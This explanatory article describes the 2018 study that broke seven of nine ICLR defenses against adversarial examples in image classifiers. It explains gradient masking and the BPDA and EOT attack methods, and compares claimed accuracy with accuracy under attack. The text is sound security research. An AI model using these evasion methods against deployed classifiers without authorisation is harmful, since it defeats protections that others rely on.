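# The 2018 study that broke most ICLR defenses against adversarial examples

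## What is an adversarial example, and how can a defense only appear to work?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The input is usually a photograph. An attacker changes its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a program that had labelled the picture a dog now labels it a truck. Research groups led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy showed in 2013 that neural networks are vulnerable to such changes. Researchers have proposed many defenses since, but most of the early ones did not work.

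In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, published in February 2018, Anish Athalye of MIT and Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, examined nine papers on defenses against adversarial examples. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted all nine for its 2018 meeting. The papers claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model, but none offered a mathematical proof. Seven of the defenses relied on depriving the attacker of useful gradients, the slopes that guide most attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of those completely and one partly. They could not reduce the robustness claimed for the other two, which used adversarial training, the practice of training a model on adversarial examples.

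### Classifiers, gradients and budgets

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values, x, scaled from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. The label with the highest probability is the classifier's answer. Here the function is always a neural network, a stack of simple layers with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that is small when the network gives the true label a high probability and large when it does not. To choose the adjustments, training uses the gradient, a list with one slope per weight. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the layers.

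An attacker can use the same method on the pixels. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, and changes each pixel's value in the direction that increases the loss.

A changed image x′ is an adversarial example for x if the classifier gets x′ wrong and the distance between the two images is small. The 2018 study used two distances. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an attacker with an l-infinity limit may alter every pixel as long as no change exceeds the limit. The l2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If one pixel changes by 0.03 and another by 0.04, the l-infinity distance is 0.04 and the l2 distance is 0.05. Athalye and his co-authors divided their l2 figures by the number of pixels, so a total distance of 1.45 on a 784-pixel image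 of a digit becomes about 0.0019.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest distance the attacker may use. For most of the nine defenses it was 0.031 in l-infinity distance, or about 8/256. A digital image normally stores each color value at one of 256 brightness levels, so the attacker may make each value up to about eight levels brighter or darker, and the result looks the same to the eye.

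Neither distance is a good model of human sight. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel, which hardly anyone would notice but which produces a large l2 distance. The budgets are conventions, and they are useful because two groups using the same one can compare results.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

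The simplest gradient attack makes one jump. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of its slope. This is the fast gradient sign method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for a stronger attack as the standard test, projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

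xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here L is the loss, θ the weights, y the true label and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the pixels. The step size α is smaller than the budget ε. The projection Π moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and any value below 0 or above 1 back into the valid range. The attacker repeats the step until the loss stops rising, and often starts again from several random points within the budget. Athalye and his co-authors ran between 100 and 10,000 steps.

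An invented classifier with two pixels can show the mechanics. Both pixels start at 0.50, and a and b are the changes to them in hundredths. The classifier outputs "cat" whenever the score m = 6 − 2a + 0.5b − ab is above zero. The true label is "cat", so the loss goes up as m goes down. The attack's budget is 0.031 and its step size is 0.01.

| Step | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Score m | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
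| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6.0 | cat |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 4.5 | cat |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2.0 | cat |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.51 | −2.5 | not cat |
| 4 | 0.531 | 0.52 | −5.4 | not cat |

At first, the attack follows the slopes by raising pixel 1 and lowering pixel 2. After one step, the slope for pixel 2 changes sign, so the attack raises that pixel instead. By step 3 the image is adversarial. Step 4 would move pixel 1 to 0.54, but the projection returns it to 0.531. The one-jump attack does badly on the same classifier because it uses only the first gradient. It moves the pixels to 0.531 and 0.469, which raises the cat score to about 7.9 instead of lowering it.

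This attack is untargeted, since any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder. The study used targeted attacks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, because an untargeted attack there could succeed by causing a minor error, such as mistaking one breed of dog for another.

### What the attacker knows, and what a failed attack is worth

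A claim of robustness is meaningful only under a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and may change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and how the defense works. If the defense draws random numbers when it classifies an image, the study's white-box attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows much less, perhaps only the labels the model returns.

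An attacker can often succeed without access to the model's gradients. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) sent images to a remote model and used the labels it returned to train a substitute. They then used the substitute's gradients to make adversarial examples and tried them on the original model. Many adversarial examples that fool one model also fool another. After 800 queries, 96% of the images they made fooled a digit classifier hosted by Amazon, though with a budget of 0.3, about ten times the one above.

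White-box access is a fair assumption because a defense that fails once its workings are known depends on a secret, and publishing the defense reveals that secret. In the slides for their conference talk, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner said that every threat model must assume the attacker has read the defense paper. An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defense after that defense has been fully specified. By the study's standard, a defense paper must include a serious attempt at an adaptive attack.

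The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under attack. Suppose PGD makes a model misclassify 20 out of 100 images. The tester reports 80%, but the true robust accuracy is *at most* 80%, because a better search might find adversarial examples for some of the other 80 images. Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that attacks give an upper bound on robustness and only a proof gives a lower one. A defense that comes with such a proof, for given inputs and a given budget, is called a certified defense.

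One successful attack within the threat model refutes a claim of robustness, but no number of failed attacks can prove it. The method of combining results from several attacks also matters. Suppose one attack fools a model on the first fifty of a hundred images and another fools it on the last fifty. The model's robust accuracy is 50% against either attack alone, but zero against an attacker who can choose between them for each image. Athalye and his co-authors therefore recommended reporting the result of the best attack on each image.

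### How gradients go missing

Suppose the two-pixel classifier now rounds each pixel to the nearest hundredth before computing the score. Changing a pixel from 0.50 by a millionth then leaves the score the same. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps between levels, where it is undefined. PGD starts at 0.50 and 0.50, finds a slope of zero for both pixels, and never moves, however many steps the tester allows. The classifier looks perfectly robust, but it still gets the image with pixels 0.53 and 0.51 wrong, which is within the budget and unchanged by the rounding.

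Goodfellow (2018) gave the general form of this trick in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. Any vulnerable network can be given h(x) = ceil(cx)/c as input instead of x, where "ceil" means rounding up to a whole number. With c = 255, this only reduces the input to ordinary 8-bit precision, so the network works as before. But h is a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

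Papernot and McDaniel's group had already named the general phenomenon gradient masking, which covers any defense that produces a model without useful gradients although adversarial examples still exist. The gradients need not be zero. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied networks trained on adversarial examples from one-step attacks and found that this training had made the loss surface curve sharply around each image. One such network had larger gradients on average than an ordinary one (0.17 against 0.10), but they pointed in poor directions. This effect was unintended, and it arose because making the one-step attack weak was an easier way to lower the training loss than becoming robust.

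The 2018 study introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that necessarily follows from a defense's design. It described three types (shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients) and gave a way to get around each.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because some step of the computation, such as rounding, has no usable slope. Numerical error can also cause them by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traces zero gradients in classifiers for a voting task to floating-point arithmetic. These classifiers often gave one answer a probability of exactly 1.

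The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defense forwards and swaps in a smooth stand-in only when computing the gradient. Say the defense is f(g(x)), where g cleans up the image and f is the ordinary classifier. A useful g has to leave a normal image nearly as it was, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat its slope as 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂  ≈  ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

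The attacker cleans the image, computes the plain classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies it to the uncleaned image. On the rounded two-pixel classifier, this follows the same path as in the table. The same method works for a layer without a useful gradient anywhere in a network, provided the attacker can find a differentiable function close to it. The gradients are slightly inaccurate, so the attack often needs more steps. The attacker uses the approximation only in the backward pass, because using it in the forward pass too made the attack many times less effective against some defenses and completely ineffective against one.

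**Stochastic gradients** come from defenses that use randomness, for example by resizing each image by a random amount before classifying it. An attacker who computes the gradient for one random draw is optimizing against a version of the model that will probably differ from the one used at test time.

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) aims at the average over all draws instead. If t is a random transformation from a distribution T, then

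∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

where E is the average over T. The right-hand side is easy to estimate: draw several transformations, compute a gradient for each, take the mean, make a step, and draw afresh for the next one. The method came from work on physical objects. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted an object that would fool a classifier from many angles, so they averaged over simulated viewpoints, lighting and camera noise. They 3D-printed a turtle that the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in only 2. Against a randomized defense the arithmetic is the same, with the defender's random draws in place of the camera's.

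**Vanishing and exploding gradients** arise when a defense runs a long loop before classifying, for example by using a second network to improve the image over many rounds. Backpropagation multiplies together one slope per round. Over a hundred rounds, slopes of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻³⁰, and slopes of 1.5 multiply to more than 10¹⁷. Gradients that small or that large are of little use for choosing a direction in which to change the image.

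Here the attacker can change variables and avoid the loop altogether. Suppose again that the defense is f(g(x)), with g now the long loop. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves alone:

x = h(z), with g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

The attacker then searches over z using the gradient of f(h(z)), which does not include g. If g replaces each image with the nearest one that some image generator can produce, the generator itself is a natural choice for h. The attacker still has to keep h(z) within the budget around the original image. The equation must also hold in practice, because if the real loop moves images it should leave unchanged, it may undo the attack by accident.

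Athalye and his co-authors listed symptoms that let a tester notice masking without knowing its cause. If the attack is working properly, one-step attacks should not beat attacks with many steps, and black-box attacks should not beat white-box ones. A larger budget should bring more success, up to 100% when there is no limit. Random guessing within the budget, even 100,000 guesses, should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. In one of the networks from Tramèr and Kurakin's group, a white-box one-step attack caused errors on 26.6% of images, while a black-box attack, using images made against a different, undefended network, caused errors on 36.3%. Athalye and his co-authors warned that these symptoms may not reveal every case of masking.

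### The record by the end of 2017

Defenses that only appeared to work were already known when the ICLR papers came out. The best-known was defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. The defender trains one network, then trains a second on the first one's output probabilities instead of the plain labels. On the first of two test networks, this cut the success rate of attacks from 95.89% to 0.45%. The same paper reports that distillation could shrink the gradients by factors of up to 10³⁰, which now seems to explain why the attacks failed.

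Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation in less than a year. Distillation inflates the raw scores that the network's last step converts into probabilities, and very large scores make the standard attacks stall. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner scaled the scores back down, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and succeeded on 96.4% of images of handwritten digits. A month later they had three new attacks that succeeded on every image. Papernot, the distillation paper's first author, also helped show that the defense could be bypassed with substitute models. His group's substitutes were not distilled, so they had usable gradients, and examples made against them also fooled the distilled network. The survey *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concluded that defenses which conceal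 gradient information are limited.

Some researchers then gave up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and tried to detect and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten detection methods they took from seven papers. Against white-box attacks designed for each method, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The results depended heavily on the attack's loss function. With the most obvious choice, a detector often looked far more robust than it was, so a tester could run a white-box attack in good faith, fail, and wrongly conclude that the detector was robust.

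## Which papers were tested, under what rules, and with what results?

ICLR set a deadline of 27 October 2017 for submissions to its 2018 meeting and scheduled its decisions for 29 January 2018. According to WIRED, Athalye, then a first-year graduate student, put up a web page three days after the acceptances came out, claiming to have broken seven of the new papers, including work from Google, Amazon and Stanford. He, Carlini and Wagner posted their paper on arXiv on 1 February. ICLR makes submissions public while reviewers are still discussing them, so anyone could have started work on attacking the defenses in the autumn. The conference opened in Vancouver on 30 April, about three months after the attacks became public.

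The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another leading conference in the field, then peer-reviewed the study and gave it one of its two best paper awards for 2018. The award gave the group a second talk, in which Carlini offered advice on testing defenses. The authors revised the paper during this period, and the results below come from the final version, dated 31 July 2018.

### Which papers qualified

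Athalye and colleagues examined only defenses that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, which excluded three papers.

Two of the three were certified defenses: *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, by Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang, and *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, by Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi. Certified defenses come with proofs of robustness, and running attacks is the wrong way to check a proof. The third was *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, by Tramèr, Kurakin and their co-authors, who train a network partly on adversarial examples made against other networks. They claimed robustness only against black-box attacks, so a successful white-box attack would not have contradicted their claim.

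The nine papers that stayed in include *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, by Xingjun Ma and colleagues, who told Athalye's group that they had not meant their method as a defense. It measures how an image lies relative to its neighbors inside the network, and uses this to tell adversarial images from normal ones. Athalye's group included it because Ma and colleagues had argued that their detector was hard to evade, and had tried and failed to evade it with an adaptive attack.

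Sources differ on how many defense papers ICLR accepted. WIRED counted 11 that proposed ways to defend against adversarial examples or detect them. The final version of the study implies 12, the nine it examined plus the three it left out. WIRED's lower count fits an early version of the study, which examined only eight. The slides for the group's ICML talks give 13 but don't list them, so the thirteenth paper remains unidentified. It may be one of several other papers on adversarial examples, such as *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, that appear in ML Anthology's *ICLR 2018*, a list of all 337 accepted papers. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, wrote that over half of the accepted defense papers claimed significantly more than they delivered, and seven papers would be over half of any of these totals.

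### The nine papers

The main idea in two of the nine is adversarial training. Mądry's group trains a network on adversarial examples that PGD generates against it during training. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Taesik Na, Jong Hwan Ko and Saibal Mukhopadhyay generate adversarial examples against one network and add them to the training data for the next.

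Ma's detector is one of the other seven. Two more change the image or how it is encoded for the network. *Thermometer Encoding*, by Jacob Buckman and colleagues, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, by Chuan Guo and colleagues, compresses each image or rebuilds parts of it to try to remove the attacker's changes.

Two papers propose defenses that rely on randomness. Guneet Dhillon and colleagues, in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, switch off randomly chosen units in the network each time it classifies an image. Cihang Xie and colleagues, in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, randomly resize each image and pad it with a random border.

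The last two each use a network that has learned what normal images look like. *PixelDefend*, by Yang Song and colleagues, makes small changes to an image so that it is more probable according to this network. *Defense-GAN*, by Pouya Samangouei, Maya Kabkab and Rama Chellappa, replaces the image with the closest one that its generator network can produce.

### How the tests worked

Athalye and colleagues tested each defense on a dataset for which its authors had claimed robustness. If a paper used both MNIST, a set of small gray images of handwritten digits, and a larger dataset, they attacked only the version for the larger one. They therefore tested six of the nine papers on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes such as airplane, dog and truck. They tested the defenses by Guo's and Xie's groups on ImageNet, and only Defense-GAN on MNIST, because it is not accurate on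 CIFAR-10. ImageNet is much harder to classify than CIFAR-10, and MNIST is much easier, so it makes little sense to rank defenses across datasets.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the group ran untargeted attacks on every test image. On ImageNet, they ran targeted attacks on 1,000 randomly chosen images, each with a random wrong class as the target. Targeted attacks are harder, which makes the ImageNet results more convincing.

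The study used standard networks as the classifiers behind the defenses. Without any attack, these networks correctly classified 99.3% of MNIST images, 95% of CIFAR-10 images and 78.0% of ImageNet images.

For l-infinity budgets the attack was PGD, with the gradients repaired where necessary by the methods described above. For l2 distances they used an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner, which has no fixed limit and treats distance as a cost. In outline, it looks for the image x′ that minimizes

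‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

where ℓ is a penalty that gets smaller as the classifier moves towards a wrong answer, and the constant c sets how much that matters compared with staying close to x. An l2 "budget" in the results is therefore a measure of how large the changes turned out to be. The group thought the choice of optimization method mattered far less than using one that takes many steps.

They also set no limit on the attacker's computing time, and in one test of Defense-GAN they ran 50,000 steps for each image. They argued that a defense that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second. For the two randomized defenses, they also reported results under a stricter rule, which counts an attack as successful only if the classifier gets the image wrong ten times out of ten.

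The attacker had white-box access in every test, and the group gave only one way to evade each defense that they could break.

Only four of the nine groups (Mądry's, Ma's, Guo's and Xie's) had released complete source code when the study was written, so Athalye and his co-authors had to rebuild the other defenses. A badly rebuilt defense may fail against an attack that the original would have withstood. To guard against this, they first reproduced the original claims using the weaker attacks from the defense papers and showed their results to the papers' authors, according to their slides. They also published their code.

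### The results

The table gives accuracy for each defense on its own, without adversarial training unless that is the defense. Most of the claimed figures are those the study attributes to the papers. The claimed figures for Dhillon's and Mądry's groups come from RobustML, a public list of defenses and attacks on them that the study's authors promoted in their slides.

| Paper | Idea | Dataset | Budget in the study | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy under the study's attack |
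|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckman and colleagues | Pixel values as ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l-infinity) | 50% | 0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Compressing or rebuilding images | ImageNet | 0.005 (l2) | over 60% | 0% |
| Ma and colleagues | Detection by distance to neighbors | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l-infinity) | no figure; own adaptive attack never succeeded | 5% |
| Dhillon and colleagues | Switching off random units | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l-infinity) | 51%, at a budget of 0.016 | 0% |
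| Xie and colleagues | Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (l-infinity) | 32.8% of images first classified correctly | 0% |
| Song and colleagues | Moving images towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l-infinity) | 46% | 9% |
| Samangouei and colleagues | Nearest image from a generator | MNIST | 0.005 (l2) | over 95%, with no limit on distance | 55% |
| Mądry and colleagues | Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l-infinity) | 46% | 47% |
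| Na and colleagues | Adversarial training in stages | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (l-infinity) | 16% | 15% |

Even PixelDefend's remaining 9% accuracy is no better than random guessing, which would get about 10% on CIFAR-10. Defense-GAN was only partly broken, because the attack fooled it on 45% of images, though this was far more than its authors had managed. The study's attack on the defense from Mądry's group left accuracy one point higher than the figure on RobustML, so it was no stronger than the attacks already tried.

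For some papers, the table does not list the highest accuracy claimed. Buckman's, Guo's, Xie's and Song's groups also proposed combining their methods with adversarial training, and RobustML lists higher figures for all four: 79%, 70%, 86% and 70%. The study did test the combination for Buckman's group, where accuracy fell from about 80% to 30%, and for Song's group, where adding PixelDefend gave no improvement over adversarial training alone. But the researchers acknowledge in their slides that they did not usually test defenses together with adversarial training. For some of these papers, the zeros therefore show that the new idea failed, but they are not results for the best system the paper offered.

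The study's budgets do not always match the original claims either. RobustML lists 4/255, or about 0.016, for Dhillon's group, so the attack that produced 0% accuracy was allowed changes about twice as large. This mismatch is fairly harmless, because the study still cut accuracy to 9% at 0.015, slightly below the claimed budget. For Xie's group, RobustML lists 10/255, or about 0.039, and the study reached 0% with a smaller budget.

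The final version also contradicts itself in three places, though none of them changes which defenses failed. For Guo's group, the budget is 0.005 in the study's summary table and 0.05 in its text. The smaller number must be the right one. The text equates its figure, a root-mean-square change per pixel value, with a distance of 0.01 on the scale that Guo's group used, which is the length of the change divided by the length of the original image:

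‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖ = RMS(x′ − x) / RMS(x)

Pixel values never exceed 1, so neither can RMS(x). A ratio of 0.01 therefore allows a root-mean-square change of at most 0.01, which rules out 0.05. A change of 0.005 fits an image of medium brightness.

The same arithmetic shows that the two l2 budgets in the table are on different scales, although both are listed as 0.005. For Defense-GAN, the study divided the total distance by the number of pixels, 784, while the root-mean-square scale used for Guo's group divides it by the square root of the number of pixels, 28. On that scale, the Defense-GAN budget would be about 0.14, nearly thirty times as large.

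Ma's detector has 5% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 in the summary table, but 2% at 0.015 in the text. The larger budget permits every change that the smaller one does, so accuracy against the best attack cannot be higher at 0.031. The 5% must come from a weaker attack or a different setup. The figures for Na's group are 15% in the table and 16% in the text, both far below the accuracy of over 70% that the study reports for Mądry's method at the same budget.

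## How were the defenses with non-differentiable steps broken?

Athalye and colleagues concluded that three of the seven broken defenses relied on shattered gradients: thermometer encoding, the image transformations, and the detector based on distances to neighbors. Each has a step without a usable gradient. Thermometer encoding turns a pixel value into ones and zeros, one of the transformations pastes in patches from other photographs, and the detector looks up an image's nearest neighbors. All three research groups knew that an attacker might target this step. Two of them attacked it themselves, but their attacks were too weak.

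### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding builds on a 2014 argument by Ian Goodfellow, one of its authors, and two colleagues. They held that adversarial examples exist because neural networks behave in a largely linear way. In a linear model, the effects of tiny changes to many pixels add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values (32 × 32 pixels in three colors), so changing each one by 0.031 can change the output a lot.

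In *Thermometer Encoding* (2018), Buckman and his co-authors tried to break this linearity by changing the form in which the network receives each pixel. With l levels, a pixel value x becomes a row of l entries:

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise, for k = 1, …, l

With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it is above the first six levels (0.1 to 0.6) but not above 0.7. If the network received the plain number 0.66, its first layer could only multiply it by a weight, so the response to the pixel would be a straight line. With the row of digits, the first layer has a separate weight for each entry, so its response is a staircase whose steps can go up or down by any amount.

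A staircase function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary PGD has no useful gradient to follow. Buckman's group built an attack to get around this, Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA). For each pixel, the attacker puts a weight on every level that the budget allows, feeds the network the weighted mix of the corresponding rows, and follows the gradient with respect to the weights. The weights are computed from adjustable scores called logits, which give the attack its name. The attack gradually concentrates each pixel's weight on a single level, and at the end the pixel takes the level with the largest weight.

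Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, running the real encoding forwards and a smooth stand-in backwards. Their stand-in is

τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

which is simply how far the pixel value is above each threshold. They print the true encoding as the floor of this stand-in, meaning the stand-in rounded down to a whole number. The example shows that this can't be right.

| Threshold k/l | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
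|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True encoding of 0.66 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stand-in | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor of stand-in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ceiling of stand-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With ten levels, the stand-in never exceeds 0.9, so rounding it down gives all zeros for every pixel value. Rounding up reproduces the encoding, because x − k/l is positive exactly when x > k/l. The error doesn't affect the attack, which uses only the stand-in's slope and never rounds the stand-in.

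That slope is 1 for every threshold below the pixel value and 0 for the rest. To estimate the slope for the pixel at 0.66, the attacker adds up the network's slopes for the first six entries. This estimate is crude because it leaves out the seventh entry, which would change next if the pixel got brighter. With ten levels and a budget of 0.031, the attacker can't change this pixel's encoding, since every value from 0.629 to 0.691 gives the same row. A pixel at 0.68 is a better target, because raising it to 0.71 switches on the seventh entry. The crude slopes work because there are enough pixels like that and the attack takes enough steps.

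LS-PGA had reduced the encoded network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 50% at a perturbation budget of 0.031, while BPDA reduced it to 0%. One likely reason is that much of LS-PGA's search covers mixed rows, with entries such as 0.4, which no real image produces. BPDA avoids this by using the real encoding in the forward pass.

Buckman's main result came from combining the encoding with adversarial training, using seven steps of LS-PGA to generate the training examples. According to the abstract, this raised the best accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10, and from 93.20% to 94.30% on MNIST. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% accuracy against LS-PGA, then used BPDA to reduce it to 20% in an early version of their paper and 30% in the final one. Mądry's adversarially trained network, without any special encoding, kept 47% accuracy at the same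 perturbation budget, so adding thermometer encoding had made adversarial training less effective. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of LS-PGA, because training a network only on weak attacks doesn't make it robust to stronger ones.

Buckman's group already had evidence that their white-box attack, LS-PGA, was unreliable. They had made adversarial examples against an ordinary adversarially trained network and tried them on the one with thermometer encoding, as a black-box attacker would. Accuracy fell to 67%, well below the 80% under LS-PGA. A white-box attacker could do the same, so the true white-box accuracy was at most 67%, and LS-PGA was missing adversarial examples for roughly one test image in eight. An accuracy of 67% would still have been a large improvement on 50%, but the real figure might be much lower.

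### Five ways to clean an image

Guo, Rana and colleagues tried to remove the attacker's changes from an image before it reached the classifier (*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, 2017). They tested five transformations on ImageNet.

| Transformation | Setting | Random? | Study's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | Average the predictions for 30 crops of 90 × 90 pixels from a 224 × 224 image | Yes | EOT |
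| Bit-depth reduction | 3 bits, or 8 brightness levels | No | BPDA |
| JPEG compression | Quality 75 out of 100 | No | BPDA |
| Total variance minimization | Drop about half the pixel values and fill them in | Yes | BPDA on random draws |
| Image quilting | Rebuild the image from 5 × 5 patches of other images | Yes | BPDA on random draws |

The first three are baselines from earlier work. Reducing the bit depth and compressing the image discard fine detail, and cropping moves the attacker's changes to places where they may have less effect. Guo and colleagues expected more from the other two.

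Total variance minimization starts by keeping a random half or so of the pixel values. It then looks for the simplest picture z that fits the original x at those pixels:

minimize over z:  ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

Here M is 1 for the values it keeps and 0 for those it drops, and ⊙ means multiplying value by value. TV is the total variation, which adds up the differences between adjacent rows and columns of pixels. In a single row with the values 0.50, 0.53, 0.50 and 0.53, the differences add up to 0.09, while a flat row scores zero. Minimizing the sum therefore smooths out small, rapid changes, and adversarial changes often look like that. The constant λ, which Guo's group set to 0.03, decides how much smoothness matters compared with fitting the kept pixels. (The formula in their paper has M the wrong way round, so that it compares the two pictures at the dropped pixels. With half the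 values dropped at random, this makes no practical difference.)

Image quilting goes further and replaces every pixel of the incoming image with pixels from clean photographs. Guo's group cut a million patches of 5 × 5 pixels out of ImageNet training images. For each patch of the incoming image, the algorithm finds the closest match or, in the stronger version, picks at random from the ten closest. It then joins the patches along cuts chosen to hide the seams. But the attacker's changes still influence which patches the algorithm picks, and this influence was enough to break the defense.

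Guo and colleagues argued that a strong defense should be both non-differentiable and random. They dismissed median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its surroundings, because an attacker can backpropagate through it. Quilting is harder to differentiate through because it involves a discrete choice of patches, and total variance minimization because it solves an optimization problem for each image. Randomness, they reasoned, would force the attacker to find one change that works for every picture the defense might produce.

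Guo and colleagues were right about what the attacker would need, but it was easier to get than they expected. Cropping and rescaling have ordinary gradients, so Athalye and colleagues only had to average them over random crops, as EOT prescribes. For the other four transformations they used the simplest form of BPDA, which treats the slope of the transformation as 1. Against quilting, the attacker runs the real algorithm with a new random choice of patches at every step, then applies the classifier's gradient at the quilted picture directly to the unquilted image. The attack on total variance minimization is the same, except that the random choice is of pixels. In both cases, BPDA supplies the missing slope while the effects of the random choices average out over the steps. A quilted picture is only a rough copy of the original, and Guo and colleagues found that quilting severely reduced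 accuracy even on normal images unless they trained the network on quilted ones. Treating quilting's slope as 1 is therefore a poor approximation at any single step, but the errors tend to average out over many steps.

The attack reduced accuracy to 0% against the strongest of the five transformations, under the tightest limit on image changes in Guo's paper. The attack was targeted, which is harder than the untargeted kind, the only kind Guo's group had considered. In the group's main comparison, which allowed changes about six times as large, cropping, total variance minimization and quilting kept between 31% and 50% accuracy.

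Athalye and colleagues tested the defenses on a standard InceptionV3 network. Guo's group ran most of their tests on ResNet-50 and found that retraining it on transformed images made the defenses much more effective. There's little reason to expect that retraining would have stopped the attack, because it applies to any classifier placed behind the transformation. But Athalye's group measured the zero accuracy only on a standard network, so the result for a retrained one is unknown.

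### Did the attack stay within Guo's threat model?

Athalye and colleagues write in the final version of their paper that they broke the defenses under the threat model each paper had considered, but this is only partly true for Guo's defense.

Guo's group used two threat models, which it called black-box and gray-box. The gray-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights but doesn't know which defense is in use. In the first experiment, this attacker made adversarial examples against an ordinary network, and the defender transformed them before classifying them. Averaging over crops classified 40–60% of the images correctly, and total variance minimization and quilting classified 30–40% correctly. When the group retrained the network on transformed images and the attacker kept using the old network, quilting withstood 80–90% of the attacks. In a third experiment, the attacker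 had the retrained network's weights but still didn't know the transformation, and the better defenses classified up to 50% of the images correctly.

The attacker didn't know about the transformation in any of these experiments, so an attack that uses it doesn't contradict the figures. Guo and colleagues also compared their defenses with the ensemble adversarial training of Tramèr's group. Against DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary between two labels, a combination of Guo's defenses kept 51.51% accuracy, while the network trained with the Tramèr group's method kept 1.84%. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored their defenses, because the attacker didn't know part of the defense.

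Athalye and colleagues describe the original experiments inaccurately. They write that Guo's group did not succeed in white-box attacks, which suggests that the group had tried some, but it hadn't run any attack that took the transformation into account. Guo and colleagues may have caused the confusion, since they once call the third experiment a white-box setting, even though the section's heading contains "Gray Box".

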